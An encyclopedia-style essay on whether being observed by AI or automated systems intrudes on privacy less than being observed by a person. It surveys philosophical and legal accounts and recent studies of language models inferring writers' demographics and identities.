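# Is being observed by an AI less of a privacy intrusion than being observed by a person?

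## What counts as observation and as a loss of privacy

Computers process much personal information that no person reads. Mail programs scan messages for spam, cameras compare faces with lists of suspects, and chatbots receive questions about illness or debt that the user may never have asked anyone. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether this intrudes on privacy as a person's reading or watching would. Some think a machine cannot intrude at all, because nobody is there to learn anything. Others think people lose privacy as soon as the information leaves their control, and still others think it depends on where the information goes and what happens as a result. Psychologists have studied the question by comparing how people behave in front of machines and in front of other people.

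In American constitutional law, "privacy" has often meant the freedom to make intimate decisions, such as whether to use contraception, without interference from the state. Philosophers call this decisional privacy. Machines that read messages raise a different issue, informational privacy, which is the condition of having facts about oneself not known, or not available, to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* traces the modern debate about informational privacy to 1890, when Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, two American lawyers worried about newspapers and photography, argued for a right "to be let alone". A fact can be private without being secret. For example, a patient's records are private even though many people in the health system know what is in them.

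It seems, then, that a person can have privacy from some people and not others. One analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy and Information Technology* treats privacy as a relation between a person, a set of facts about her, and a set of individuals from whom she wants to keep those facts. For example, a woman's drinking can be private from her employer even if her sister knows about it. Much of the disagreement about machines is over whether a program could belong to that set of individuals, and whether it would need to for its observation to count as a loss of privacy.

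### Five cases

A machine can record personal information, process it (compute something from it, such as a spam score), store it, and act on it, for example by showing an advertisement or refusing a loan. None of these actions guarantees that a person will also read the information.

The four also occur in different combinations. In *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, the legal scholar Ryan Calo (2011) mentions airport scanners that recorded an image of the traveller's naked body but usually deleted it immediately, so they stored almost nothing. Gmail at that time scanned users' mail for keywords and showed matching advertisements. It therefore processed the mail and acted on it, but Google assured users that no human saw any of it.

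The rest of this discussion uses one example. Late one night, Ana types into a box on her screen that she drinks too much and is afraid of losing her job. The cases that follow differ only in what happens to her words.

- Case A: a human stranger reads the message.
- Case B: a program processes the message and deletes it, and nobody could have read it.
- Case C: a company stores the message where its staff could read it, but nobody has.
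- Case D: software flags the message, and a reviewer then reads it.
- Case E: nobody reads the message, but software acts on it, for instance by raising the price of Ana's insurance.

Nobody has read a word in B or C, but the two cases differ in what somebody could still do. In D, the observation starts with a machine and ends with a person. Case E closely resembles an example from Calo, who imagines police asking a psychologist for her session notes and promising that no officer will look at them. Instead, software will scan the notes for any mention of smoking marijuana and send a ticket to the address on file.

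### Loss, violation and harm

A loss of privacy is any reduction in someone's privacy, whether or not anyone is at fault. The philosophers Elliott and Soifer (2022), in *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, give the example of a sheet of paper that blows out of a window and lands in front of someone who reads it without meaning any harm. The writer has lost privacy even though nobody has done anything wrong.

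A violation is a loss, or an attempt at one, that wrongs the person. Kevin Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, contrasts a passer-by who cannot help overhearing a couple through their open window with a spy who picks up the same conversation through closed windows with a laser microphone. The couple lose the same words both times, but only the spy violates their privacy. (Macnish uses the term a little more narrowly. If the couple foil the spy by pointing loudspeakers at the glass, he thinks the spy has still acted wrongly but has not violated their informational privacy.)

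The distinction between reducing someone's privacy and violating it matters more for machines than for people. In *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) note that a violation, as usually understood, presupposes a right to privacy and a moral agent who infringes it. They therefore write about what "diminishes" privacy and leave open whether an AI system is a moral agent. If it is not, it might still reduce Ana's privacy, but only the people who built or used it could violate her privacy.

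Privacy losses also vary in size. Cofone and Robertson (2018), in *Privacy Harms*, treat privacy as a continuum and use Bayesian statistics, the mathematics of revising beliefs in the light of evidence, to formalise the idea that your privacy depends on how much other people know about you. On that view, Ana loses less to a reader who already suspected that she drank, or to one who has no idea who she is. Elliott and Soifer illustrate the point about anonymity with a woman who has to go out in public with only a small towel to cover her. Her best course may be to wrap it round her head, so that people who see her body cannot connect it with her.

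Harm is separate from loss of privacy, as Macnish illustrates with the example of a public figure who leaves his diary in a café and returns to find it on a stranger's table. In one version, she has read it out of nosiness but will never do anything about it, so he has lost privacy but suffers no further consequence. In another, a phone call kept her from opening it, but she guesses from the look on his face that the contents must be damaging and demands £100,000 to keep quiet. He now faces blackmail, though he has lost no privacy if that requires someone to have read the diary. Macnish thinks he is worse off when he is blackmailed over the unread diary than when it is read without consequence, which seems right.

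Elliott and Soifer name the two interests that the diary story separates. Privacy per se is our interest in how other people perceive us, and a security interest is our interest in not being harmed through what is known about us. A "perfect voyeur", a figure they take from the philosopher Tony Doyle, watches someone and never uses what he sees to hurt her. He violates her privacy without affecting her security interests.

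Calo instead distinguishes two kinds of privacy harm. Subjective harm is the anxiety or embarrassment a person feels when she believes she is being watched and does not want to be. Objective harm is the use of information against the person it concerns, when she did not expect that use or had no choice about it. He compares them to assault and battery in tort law, where assault is the anticipation of an unwanted touch and battery is the touch itself.

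### Four ways to be less of an intrusion

Someone who says that a machine's reading is "less of an intrusion" than a person's may mean that it involves a smaller loss of privacy, is a less serious wrong, does less harm, or causes less discomfort. People easily confuse these meanings, and can treat an argument that establishes one as if it established another.

The first distinction is between a loss of privacy and a wrong. In both Case A and Case D, one person reads the same sentence, so if neither reader knows Ana, the losses are about equal. But if the stranger in Case A picked up her unlocked phone and scrolled through it, while the reviewer in Case D was working under rules that Ana had understood and accepted, the stranger has wronged her and the reviewer probably has not. If the company had promised her that no person would ever look, the reviewer's reading would also be a wrong, but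 the loss would be no larger.

The harm can also be out of proportion to the loss of privacy. The stranger in Case A may think a little less of Ana and forget her by morning. In Case E no one forms any opinion of her, but she pays more for insurance. Register and colleagues list eight values that privacy serves, including how others interpret a person, how she sees herself, her autonomy, and her security from harm by institutions. Case A mostly affects how others interpret Ana, while Case E mostly affects her security from harm by institutions. So a person could consistently say that Case E involves a smaller loss of privacy than Case A, or none, and still much prefer to be in Case A.

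Ana's discomfort depends on what she believes, which may be wrong. In Case B, she can spend the night ashamed because she thinks somebody is reading along, though no person saw or could have seen her message. In Case D, she sleeps well if she never hears about the reviewer. Calo counts such unwelcome feelings as harm, so he accepts that a man who imagines through mental illness that he is under surveillance suffers a privacy harm, while the victim of a Peeping Tom whom nobody ever discovers does not. Many people will resist the second conclusion, but they can accept it if they distinguish "harm" from "violation", since Calo agrees that the undiscovered Tom violates his victim's privacy. Separating discomfort from the harm of having information used against one also matters in practice, because a questionnaire can measure how uneasy people feel in front of a machine but not whether their insurance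 premiums went up.

Case C is awkward on any of these measures. Nobody has read the message or done anything with it, and if Ana does not know that the company kept it, she feels nothing either. For Elliott and Soifer, stored information that no one looks at creates a risk that privacy will be violated but does not itself violate it. Calo likewise thinks that someone whose information might be misused has not yet been harmed, just as someone who might get burned has not yet been burned. Philosophers in the neo-republican tradition understand freedom as not being at anyone's mercy, so on their view Ana is already in a worse position before anyone opens the file. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this view by comparison with the slave of a good master, who may have nothing to complain of today but knows that this could change whenever the master decides.

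### Three accounts of what a loss is

Whether Ana has lost any privacy in Cases B, C and E depends on what counts as losing privacy. On the access account, which Macnish holds, a person loses privacy only when someone actually obtains the information. His main example is a diary whose owner panics when he sees it on the wrong table, then finds that no one has opened it and he has lost no privacy.

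On the control account, privacy is control over whether and how information about oneself reaches others. The diary's owner had therefore already lost some privacy during the half-hour when someone else could choose whether to open it, and Ana loses some in Case C as soon as the company can decide who reads her message.

Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, explains her view of privacy as contextual integrity in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019). On this view, privacy is preserved when information flows according to the legitimate norms of its social setting, and violated when a flow breaches them. The norms specify whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. For example, a patient's diagnosis may properly go to a specialist but not to a stranger.

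The choice of definition can matter a good deal. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the American and British intelligence agencies NSA and GCHQ were collecting internet and telephone data in bulk, for analysts to search later. This was Case C on the scale of whole populations. Critics called it a massive invasion of privacy, while officials saw no threat to privacy in the collection itself. Macnish suggests that the critics were defining privacy in terms of control and the officials in terms of access. He accepts the officials' definition but agrees with the critics that the programmes did harm.

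Contextual integrity does not automatically settle Ana's case, because the norms may not exist yet. *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, an online glossary by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, lists three possible results of comparing an information flow with the norms of its setting. The flow can conform to the norms, breach one, or fall into a "lacuna", where no norm covers it. Both a breach and a lacuna call for examining whose interests the practice affects and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. A confession typed to a program at midnight is arguably a lacuna, because people have settled expectations about what a doctor or a friend may do with a confession, but few about what software may do with one.

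The access account also has a gap, because it does not say who or what counts as "someone". Register and colleagues distinguish weak from strong access. Weak access is the mere acquisition of information, which a security camera can do. Strong access also requires a subject that perceives or understands the information. The stranger in Case A has strong access to Ana's message, and the program in Case B has at least weak access. Register and colleagues do not quite settle whether weak access reduces privacy. At one point they write that both kinds do, and later that strong access marks a reduction in privacy while weak access involves only hypothetical risks. Macnish argues in *Mass Surveillance* (2020) that surveillance by automated systems alone involves no significant loss of privacy, and the American judge Richard Posner held that information has to reach a "sentient being" before there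 is any invasion of privacy.

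## The argument that only a person can take away privacy

Posner and Macnish both rely on a short argument:

1. A person loses privacy only when someone who understands the information obtains it.
2. Machines do not understand information.
3. So a machine alone takes away no privacy.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, but it covers only what a machine does alone. Defenders of the argument agree that Ana loses privacy in Case D, because a reviewer reads her message after software flags it. They deny that she loses any in Case B, where a program deletes the message; Case C, where the company keeps it but no employee has looked at it; or Case E, where software raises the price of her insurance.

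Whether AI systems understand anything is a separate dispute, but suppose for now that they do not. The argument then depends on premise 1, which says that someone takes away privacy only if they both obtain the information and understand it. A thief who steals a diary in a language he cannot read has obtained the information without understanding it. A colleague who knows the language but finds the diary locked has not obtained the information. If premise 1 is true, neither has taken any of the writer's privacy.

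### From Posner to Macnish

In December 2005 Posner, a federal appeals judge, published an article in the Washington Post calling for wider electronic surveillance of people in the United States, including people not suspected of anything. A terrorist's innocent neighbour, he pointed out, may know something useful without realising it. Computers would sift the data first, looking for names, addresses and phone numbers of intelligence value. Posner thought this sifting could not invade anyone's privacy, because "a computer is not a sentient being", and that it even protected privacy by keeping most of the data away from human officers.

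The legal scholar Daniel Solove attacked the article in a post now on the Privacy + Security Blog. He wrote that, by Posner's reasoning, the government could tap every phone and put cameras in people's homes, as long as only computers collected the results. Solove also found the article hard to reconcile with a 2004 ruling in which Posner said that disclosing a medical record would invade a patient's privacy even if nobody could tell whose record it was. But the two positions are compatible if Posner thinks that a person invades the patient's privacy by seeing the record, even without knowing whose it is.

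Posner repeated his view in a law review in 2008. Ian Kerr writes in *Schrödinger's Robot* (2019) that most judges and scholars who have considered the question agree with Posner, although Kerr does not.

Britain's best-known defender of the argument is David Omand, a former head of GCHQ. *Automate and chill*, by the journalist Wendy Grossman, describes a debate in July 2013, soon after Snowden's disclosures, at which a questioner suggested that staff with access to so much data would be tempted to look through it. Omand replied that people might be safer with computers "because they're not conscious". He argued that a thousand human readers might give in to temptation, while the machines do not really read anything.

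Omand later made this a point about the meaning of words, writing in *Evidence for the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament* (2015) that "observation implies observers, human beings". The same sentence appears in *Snowden revelations* (2014), his article for Prospect magazine. He said that GCHQ had bulk access to internet traffic, but that nobody was conducting mass surveillance because its analysts saw only a small, authorised part of that traffic.

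Omand compared bulk scanning to his bank's fraud checks at the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Privacy and Security Inquiry Public Evidence Session 8* (2014). His bank runs every card payment he makes through an algorithm. Occasionally an automated message asks whether he was really in Sweden buying herring, and a person investigates only if he says no. He did not mind the algorithm at all. Omand admitted that the analogy is rough. The bank is protecting his money and asks him before anyone investigates, while GCHQ does not check with its targets. His example shows that people can reasonably accept some automated scanning, but they might accept it because it serves them, not because a computer does it.

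Companies have used the argument too. The Nation's *Computer Programs Are People, Too* calls it "the Google defense", after Google's answer to people who asked whether it was reading their Gmail. The article also mentions an earlier case in which a US attorney defended scanning Harvard users' messages on the same grounds.

The argument can also be used to limit state surveillance, as Matthew Tokson did around 2010 in *Automation and the Fourth Amendment*. The Fourth Amendment protects Americans against unreasonable searches, but the Supreme Court has held that people give up this protection for information they voluntarily disclose to a third party. Internet users disclose almost everything they do online to their service providers, so the rule threatened to leave them with no protection there. Tokson replied that most of this information reaches only automated equipment. In his view, people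 who expose information only to machines suffer "no cognizable loss of privacy", so they have not given up their Fourth Amendment protection.

Tokson had a historical reason to worry. In 1928 the Supreme Court decided that the Fourth Amendment did not cover telephone calls, and the FBI later recorded as many as 500,000 of them between 1941 and the mid-1960s. Posner and Tokson agree that people lose no privacy when a computer reads their information. But Posner concludes that the government may let its computers read it, while Tokson concludes that the government may not freely take what a company's computers have read.

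Macnish stated the argument most exactly in 2020. He defines informational privacy in terms of actual access to private information by someone who can understand it, so a system without understanding cannot diminish privacy by itself. Unlike Omand, he is willing to call automated collection "mass surveillance", and he considers it deeply problematic, but he thinks loss of privacy is not the main problem with it.

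Posner asks whether the observer is sentient, Omand whether it is conscious, Tokson whether it is human, and Macnish whether it understands. The same observer can pass some of these tests and fail others.

### Why people mind being seen

Elliott and Soifer ask us to imagine a neighbour's cat watching someone go about her day. A few people might feel self-conscious, but most would agree that the cat does not threaten her privacy in the way that its owner would. Since a cat is sentient, an observer's sentience cannot be enough to threaten privacy. In an earlier paper, *Nonstandard Observers and the Nature of Privacy* (2014), Elliott and Soifer explained the difference between such unusual observers and ordinary human ones by arguing that privacy matters to us because we care how others see us.

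Elliott and Soifer think this concern is very old. Early human groups had to judge who would be dependable in a crisis, so being judged well mattered. They also mention Rousseau's story that as soon as people lived together and danced, each wanted to be seen as the best dancer, though they admit the story is poor history.

How people see someone depends on what they know or believe about her, so anyone who wants to be seen in a certain way will want some control over what others find out. She usually has this control because she knows more about herself than they do, though there are exceptions, such as parents who understand a small child better than the child does. Elliott and Soifer call this advantage epistemic privilege. It lets her decide what to reveal to whom, and so build different personae for different people. Ana might let her sister see how worried she is, while her employer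 sees only someone who always arrives on time. If people already knew everything about her, she could not build a persona for them, and on this theory she would have no privacy from them.

People also work out who they are partly by seeing how others respond to them. Someone who wants to seem witty might make a joke that nobody laughs at. She may decide that her friends have no sense of humour, but more often she will conclude that she is less witty than she had hoped. Elliott and Soifer call this a feedback loop and think it helps people become autonomous. They do not claim that anyone has an absolute right to control her image, which can also be affected by chance, as when a teetotal acquaintance happens to see her walking into a liquor store.

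Automated data-gathering seems to threaten both epistemic privilege and control. Software can combine so much information about a person that it holds at least as much about her as she knows, and it builds a profile of her without regard for what she wanted to reveal. Elliott and Soifer accept that this happens. But they argue that epistemic privilege and control matter because of how other people will perceive us, and that a computer's profile is not much like a human perception. When a person learns about Ana's drinking, their reaction, such as pity or disapproval, is part of what it means to them. The cat doesn't react in that way, and Elliott and Soifer think the software doesn't either.

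They consider whether a machine could take part in the feedback loop. People do adapt to credit-scoring systems, for instance by making small purchases on a credit card and paying them off promptly. But most people never see the profiles that software makes of them, and someone could reasonably say that she would still be herself with a bad credit rating. Her friends' opinion of her matters more to her sense of who she is.

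Elliott and Soifer think that privacy per se may survive even if a person later reads what the machine collected, provided that the reader cannot tell whom the information is about. Their example of the woman with the towel round her head illustrates this. Posner's *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* (2008) suggests a different answer. He imagines that a stranger in a remote country sees secretly taken nude photographs of a woman, which are then destroyed. He calls this an invasion of privacy, though it has no practical consequences for her. So people who accept premise 1 can still disagree about whether the observer has to know whom he is observing.

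The cat example is weaker evidence for premise 1 than it first appears. A cat cannot understand what it sees, record it, tell anyone or act on it, and any of these limits could explain why people do not mind being seen by one. If the cat's owner put a camera on its collar, the cat would understand no more than before, but many people would close the curtains. Elliott and Soifer could plausibly reply that people would be closing them against whoever might watch the recording. Still, the original example shows only that an observer without understanding takes away no privacy if it also keeps no record and does nothing with what it sees. Of Ana's five cases, only Case B has such an observer.

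### The perfect voyeur

To show that privacy per se is more than a security interest, Elliott and Soifer need a case in which one person observes another and nothing else happens. Posner's example of the photographs comes close. He says the woman might be upset to learn about the stranger, and he counts her distress as a real harm, but he sees no rational basis for it and compares it to nightmares after a horror film. He thinks she would have a stronger grievance if the stranger blackmailed her. Elliott and Soifer can explain why her distress is reasonable, since she cares how people see her and someone has seen her in a way she did not choose.

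Tony Doyle's *Privacy and perfect voyeurism* (2009) describes a "perfect voyeur" who causes no distress either. He watches or listens in secret, and nobody ever discovers him or learns what he saw. His victim's life goes exactly as it would have without him. If he has still wronged her, then a person can wrong someone just by watching, and an account of privacy that mentions only harmful uses of information is incomplete.

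Elliott and Soifer draw that lesson, but Doyle himself argues that perfect voyeurism is not wrong. He examines attempts by the philosophers Stanley Benn, Daniel Nathan and James Moor to show that it is, and concludes that all fail. He would punish voyeurs severely if their victims found out or if they made public what they saw, because the harm could then be grave. He regards the feeling that the undetected voyeur has also done wrong as a stubborn intuition.

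The view that people can be wronged by watching they don't know about is hard to give up. If a woman discovered that a neighbour had spent years watching her through a hole in the wall, she would hardly think that he began to wrong her only when she found it. Doyle can say that the harm began that day, but she would be complaining about the years before it.

Even if the intuition is correct, it shows only that a human observer can wrong someone without harming her, and not that only an observer who understands can take away her privacy, as premise 1 requires. *What Peeping Tom Did Wrong* (2011) lists deceit and breaking social conventions among the troubling features of voyeurism, which it calls "something of a moral misdemeanor". Someone who hides a camera in a bathroom, and has software analyse and delete the pictures before anyone can see them, also deceives people and breaks those conventions.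 A defender of premise 1 can agree that he wrongs them, but would have to say that he takes none of their privacy.

### Messages that staff could read at will

In Case C, nobody at the company has opened Ana's message, but any of its staff could do so tomorrow. Premise 1 implies that she has lost no privacy so far. Privacy International objects in *Computers vs Humans* that governments which count only human viewing as an interference with privacy are denying that they interfere with it in most of the communications they intercept. If the law protected people only against actual losses of privacy, as premise 1 defines them, a company or a government could legally keep everyone's messages indefinitely.

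Omand's defence also depends on analysts looking only at what the rules allow, and Privacy International gives a reason to doubt that they do. In 2009 the court that supervises American foreign-intelligence surveillance learned that the NSA had spent two and a half years searching phone records with a list of numbers, almost 90 per cent of which did not meet the required standard of suspicion. Grossman similarly replies to Omand's remark about temptation that, although nobody can bribe or blackmail a computer, someone could bribe or blackmail the people who decide what it searches for.

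A member of the Intelligence and Security Committee asked Omand about critics who think that collecting bulk data itself infringes privacy. He replied that "we would be right to worry" if the data were in the hands of an authoritarian government with no legal safeguards or oversight, but that Britain had both. He also opposed keeping the material for years in case it became useful. These answers are sensible, but they do not depend on whether computers are conscious. The authoritarian government's computers are no more conscious than GCHQ's, and its officers might have read just as few messages. The two cases differ in who could read the messages and what would stop those people from misusing them.

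Defenders of premise 1 can reply, as Elliott and Soifer do, that Ana's privacy is only at risk, just as a man who leaves his front door unlocked risks losing his television but still has it. They can still criticise the company for creating the risk. This reply also fits how we talk about the owner of the diary in the café, who is relieved to find that nobody has opened it.

The reply has drawbacks, however. Elliott and Soifer themselves conclude that people who worry about their privacy when machines gather information about them are "largely mistaken", so a very common complaint is based on a confusion. And if the real issue is risk, the company cannot answer Ana by pointing out that nobody has read her message yet. It has to tell her how many people could read it, for how long, and what would happen to an employee who read it without permission.

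Their theory also has an internal difficulty. Suppose the company storing the message is Ana's employer. Each morning she greets colleagues who may know that she drinks. She cannot tell what persona she has to them, or whether her efforts to seem fine look brave or ridiculous. Perhaps none of them has formed a new opinion of her, but she has lost some of her ability to manage how they see her. Elliott and Soifer describe persona-building as "the fundamental activity characteristic of privacy per se", so they need to explain why this interference with it does not reduce her privacy. They could say that privacy depends on how others actually perceive her and that her uncertainty is a separate problem, but the uncertainty seems to damage what they say makes privacy valuable.

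One could instead weaken premise 1. Kerr quotes the legal scholar Bruce Boyden, who argues that under American wiretap law an interception requires "at least the potential for human awareness" of a message's contents. Under that test, applied to privacy in general, Case C would be a loss of privacy and Case B still would not, because nobody could have read the message. This seems a better result. But anyone who adopts the test accepts that Ana can lose privacy before any person learns anything about her, which is much closer to the control account.

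### A machine that ruins someone

Case E raises a different objection. Grossman writes that if automated processing puts you on a no-fly list, wrecks your credit score or denies your claim for benefits, it is no consolation that no human has read your email. Elliott and Soifer give similar examples, including one from Macnish in which a robot detects that someone has broken the law and starts legal action against him without any person forming an opinion of him. Premise 1 would be absurd if it meant that such machines were harmless.

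Elliott and Soifer would say that Ana's insurer has damaged her security interests but not her privacy per se. A machine can do this kind of damage without understanding anything. Macnish similarly thinks the main problems with automated surveillance are not privacy problems. So the objection fails, at least against these philosophers.

But this defence makes the argument much less reassuring. Omand told the public not to worry about computerised scanning, and Google told its users that no human was reading their mail. If a machine can ruin someone without taking any of her privacy, she learns little about whether she is safe from knowing that no human reads her messages. She also needs to know what the machine can do to her. Omand did discuss safeguards, but Solove complains that Posner ignored the power that surveillance gives the government and the possibility that the government will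 abuse it.

The defence also changes what the law has to cover. If Ana has lost no privacy in Case E, a law that protects only privacy in this narrow sense doesn't protect her, and she will need other rules about how insurers and public authorities may use information. Grossman notes that European data protection law doesn't distinguish between access by machines and access by people. A defender of premise 1 could support such a law, but would have to say that much of what it protects is something other than privacy.

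This is partly a disagreement about a word. If Elliott and Soifer condemn the insurer as strongly as anyone else does, it may not matter much to Ana whether they call her loss a loss of privacy. But their distinction misses a difference in how the software might have learned that she drinks. She might have stated it on the insurer's application form, knowing that her answer would affect the price, or the software might have found it in the message she typed late at night. No person reads either, and the price goes up by the same amount. Her security interest seems to suffer equally in both cases, and her privacy per se not at all, but she has a much stronger complaint about the message. Elliott and Soifer could call the use of the message a breach of confidence, but they would then need to explain what makes it confidential without saying that it was private. Otherwise, they would have to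 accept that how information reaches a machine can matter to privacy even when no person sees it.

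## Whether an AI system can count as an observer

The second premise of Posner's and Macnish's argument is that machines do not understand information. When Posner wrote in 2005, few people would have disputed it, because the computers he had in mind looked for names, addresses and phone numbers. Today the program in Case B, which processes Ana's message and deletes it, might be a language model. It could answer her, suggest that she talk to a doctor, and infer things about her that she never mentioned. If that amounts to understanding, the second premise is false, and the argument no longer shows that Ana keeps her privacy when only a machine has her message.

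### Müller's dilemma

One early reply to Posner tried to avoid the question of whether machines understand. The philosopher Vincent Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, argued that computerised surveillance breaches privacy whatever the answer is. He wrote the paper in 2007, after President Bush had admitted that the NSA was listening in on Americans without court orders. It runs as follows:

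1. Agencies analyse people's data by data mining, which means searching it for patterns that nobody had in mind when setting up the records.
2. A machine that analyses data either understands it or does not.
3. If the machine understands the data, it breaches privacy.
4. If the machine does not understand the data, a human being has to complete the analysis, and that breaches privacy.
5. So data mining breaches privacy.

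The conclusion follows from the premises, but Müller says little in defence of premise 3. He argues that privacy concerns access by other persons, and that nobody can violate it unless someone understands the information. This makes understanding necessary for a violation, but premise 3 requires it to be sufficient, and also requires a machine that understands to count as "someone". Müller could be brief because he thought that no machine of the time understood anything. He wrote that it was "almost universally agreed" that computers lacked intentional states, which are mental states about something in the world, such as a belief about Ana.

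So in practice his case depended on premise 4. Terrorists are very rare, and a program designed to miss none of them will also flag many innocent people, whom an investigator then has to rule out. Even an expert who favoured data mining thought its results should never trigger police action automatically. Müller concluded that data mining for security without any human involvement was "currently impossible".

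Müller was right to write "currently", although premise 4 had exceptions even then. His own paper includes one, a phone company's computer that adds up a customer's calls and prints the bill without understanding anything and without anyone's help. He thinks it would be silly to worry about that computer. He shows only that machines without understanding could not finish one difficult job, which was telling terrorists apart from everybody else.

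Machines can now finish many more jobs alone. In Case E, a language model could read Ana's message, classify her as a problem drinker and pass the result to software that raises her premium. No person completes the analysis, so premise 4 is false of this system. Perhaps an insurer ought not to trust a model that far, but insurers can rely on bad systems, and premise 4 requires that a person actually looks.

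A defender of the dilemma might use premise 4 to argue that any machine that does this job must understand, since one without understanding could not do it, and that premise 3 therefore applies to it. But the phone bill shows that this argument does not work for every job, so we would need some independent reason to think that judging people from their messages takes understanding. Without one, the dilemma does not cover machines that neither understand what they process nor need anyone's help with it. In 2007 these were mostly things like billing computers, which worried nobody, but they may now include the system Ana's insurer uses.

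### Kerr's answer: what the machine knows

Kerr tries to close that gap by requiring less than human understanding. He asks what the other party knows, whereas Tokson asked whether a court would recognise a loss of privacy. Kerr starts from the philosopher David Matheson's definition, under which a person has privacy about a fact in relation to another party if and only if that party does not know it.

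Kerr then loosens the definition in two ways, following the philosopher Martijn Blaauw. Like Cofone and Robertson, he treats privacy as a matter of degree. He also allows that a party can reduce someone's privacy without knowledge in the full sense. If Ana's employer has good reason to believe that she drinks, she has lost some privacy, even if he cannot be certain.

Kerr's account of belief makes it easier for a machine to qualify as an observer. For him, a belief is just the affirmation that something is true, or a disposition to affirm it. The belief must come from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. His example is the American retailer Target, which used an algorithm to identify pregnant customers from their purchases. A person who noticed cocoa-butter lotion, a large bag, zinc and magnesium supplements and a bright blue rug in a woman's trolley might conclude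 that she was pregnant. If the algorithm correctly reaches the same conclusion from the same evidence, Kerr thinks it has diminished her privacy just as the person would have.

An obvious objection is that a thermometer is also reliable, but nobody thinks it knows how warm the room is. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars concluded that a knower must also recognise its own reliability. This condition excludes thermometers, but it may also exclude small children, who know when they need a clean nappy. Kerr prefers a milder condition from Robert Brandom. The knower must respond reliably to the facts and grasp what would support the belief and what would follow from it, but it need not be able to put its reasons into words.

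Kerr's evidence that machines met this condition is rather thin. He describes Xavier, a robot that Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1990s, which estimated its position in a building and revised the estimate as new sensor readings came in. Engineers call such an estimate a "belief", but it is a set of probabilities over places in a corridor, and it seems doubtful that Xavier had reasons for it. However, Kerr wrote in 2019 that Amazon's assistant Alexa and the talking doll Hello Barbie could not form beliefs, so they did not diminish anyone's privacy unless they passed information to something more sophisticated.

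According to Kerr, a machine diminishes Ana's privacy by forming a reliable belief about her, and can violate it by acting on that belief in ways that affect her chances in life. He insists that the machine need not be conscious to do either.

His account also helps distinguish the two ways an insurer's software might learn that Ana drinks. He says that someone with a right to privacy about a fact can expect others to remain ignorant of it. Ana gave up that expectation by answering a question on the application form, but not by typing a message late at night. In the second case, she can complain that the insurer's software knows about her drinking at all, even before it affects her premium. Elliott and Soifer's distinction does not cover that complaint.

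### What language models can infer about a writer

Whether machines form reliable beliefs about people is partly an empirical question, and there is now much better evidence than Xavier. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who donated them along with their age, gender and country. They first removed every message that a filter flagged as stating something like the user's age, religion or family role. Then they asked Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages.

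They scored the answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong labels and missed ones. The model scored 0.86 on country, 0.76 on gender and 0.51 on age. Giving everyone the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. For country and gender, the first 5 per cent of a person's history was usually enough. Some of these results are less impressive than they sound, since writing in Portuguese, for example, narrows down a user's likely country. But in the messages that remained, users had not told the chatbot their country, gender or age.

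The model correctly identified 89 per cent of the men but only half of the women, and it placed none of the 59 users over 45 in the right age bracket. Zaman and Garimella studied 600 of the model's written explanations and found the same few stereotypes repeatedly. The model treated technical questions as a sign of a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and up-to-date interests as a sign of youth. It is unclear whether the women it misclassified lost privacy or were only described falsely. On Kerr's account, a false belief takes away no privacy, because nobody has learned a fact. Many of the women would still mind. Prejudiced people make similar mistakes, and Elliott and Soifer say that being misjudged by such people is one of the things we care about.

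Language models can sometimes identify a writer from a single text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested this without giving the models web access or a list of candidates. Their private test set held 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, and neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of them. On recent Reddit comments, it gave the right username 31 per cent of the time, and 69 per cent for people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year.

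The model can recognise a person from their writing only if its training data contained enough of it. Claude Opus 5.5, a slightly older model, named the author of fewer than 2 per cent of texts by people it rated as completely unknown to it. So Ana's message is probably safe from this kind of recognition if she has never published much, but it may not be if she posts on Reddit every day. In Case A, anonymity limits her loss because the human stranger would almost certainly not know who she is, whereas a language model might identify her from the same few lines.

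These results also bear on Sellars's stricter condition, that a knower must recognise its own reliability. When Fable 5.2 reported at least 25 per cent confidence in a name, it was right 87 per cent of the time, and only 0.3 per cent of its answers were both wrong and highly confident. Desai and colleagues could also predict how well a model would do on someone's writing by first asking it how familiar it was with that person. These models seem to have at least a rough ability to tell their good guesses from their bad ones.

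It does not extend to every model or task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did worst at naming authors but reported the highest average confidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on three texts whose style misleads readers about the writer's age. The models misjudged ages, their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, and they did not correct their mistakes when they explained their answers. Three texts chosen to be misleading cannot show how often this happens, but a system that meets Sellars's condition when it names a reviewer may fail it when it guesses someone's age.

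None of this shows by itself that the models understand what they read. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) turned Reddit comments into lists of numbers and trained simple programs on them, such as logistic regression, which essentially adds up weighted scores. Even these programs picked up signals of the writers' gender and age. The software that produced the numbers contributed to this result, but nobody would say that a weighted sum understands a Reddit comment. Zaman and Garimella found something similar when they ran a conventional classifier for comparison. It scored 0.64 on gender, compared with the language model's 0.76.

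So a machine can be right about people without understanding them, but accuracy satisfies only the first half of Brandom's condition. The second half is about whether the machine can reason with its conclusions. A logistic regression can label Ana's message "problem drinker, 93 per cent" but can't do anything further with that label. A chatbot can connect her drinking with her fear of losing her job, and drop that conclusion if she explains that she was quoting a character in a novel.

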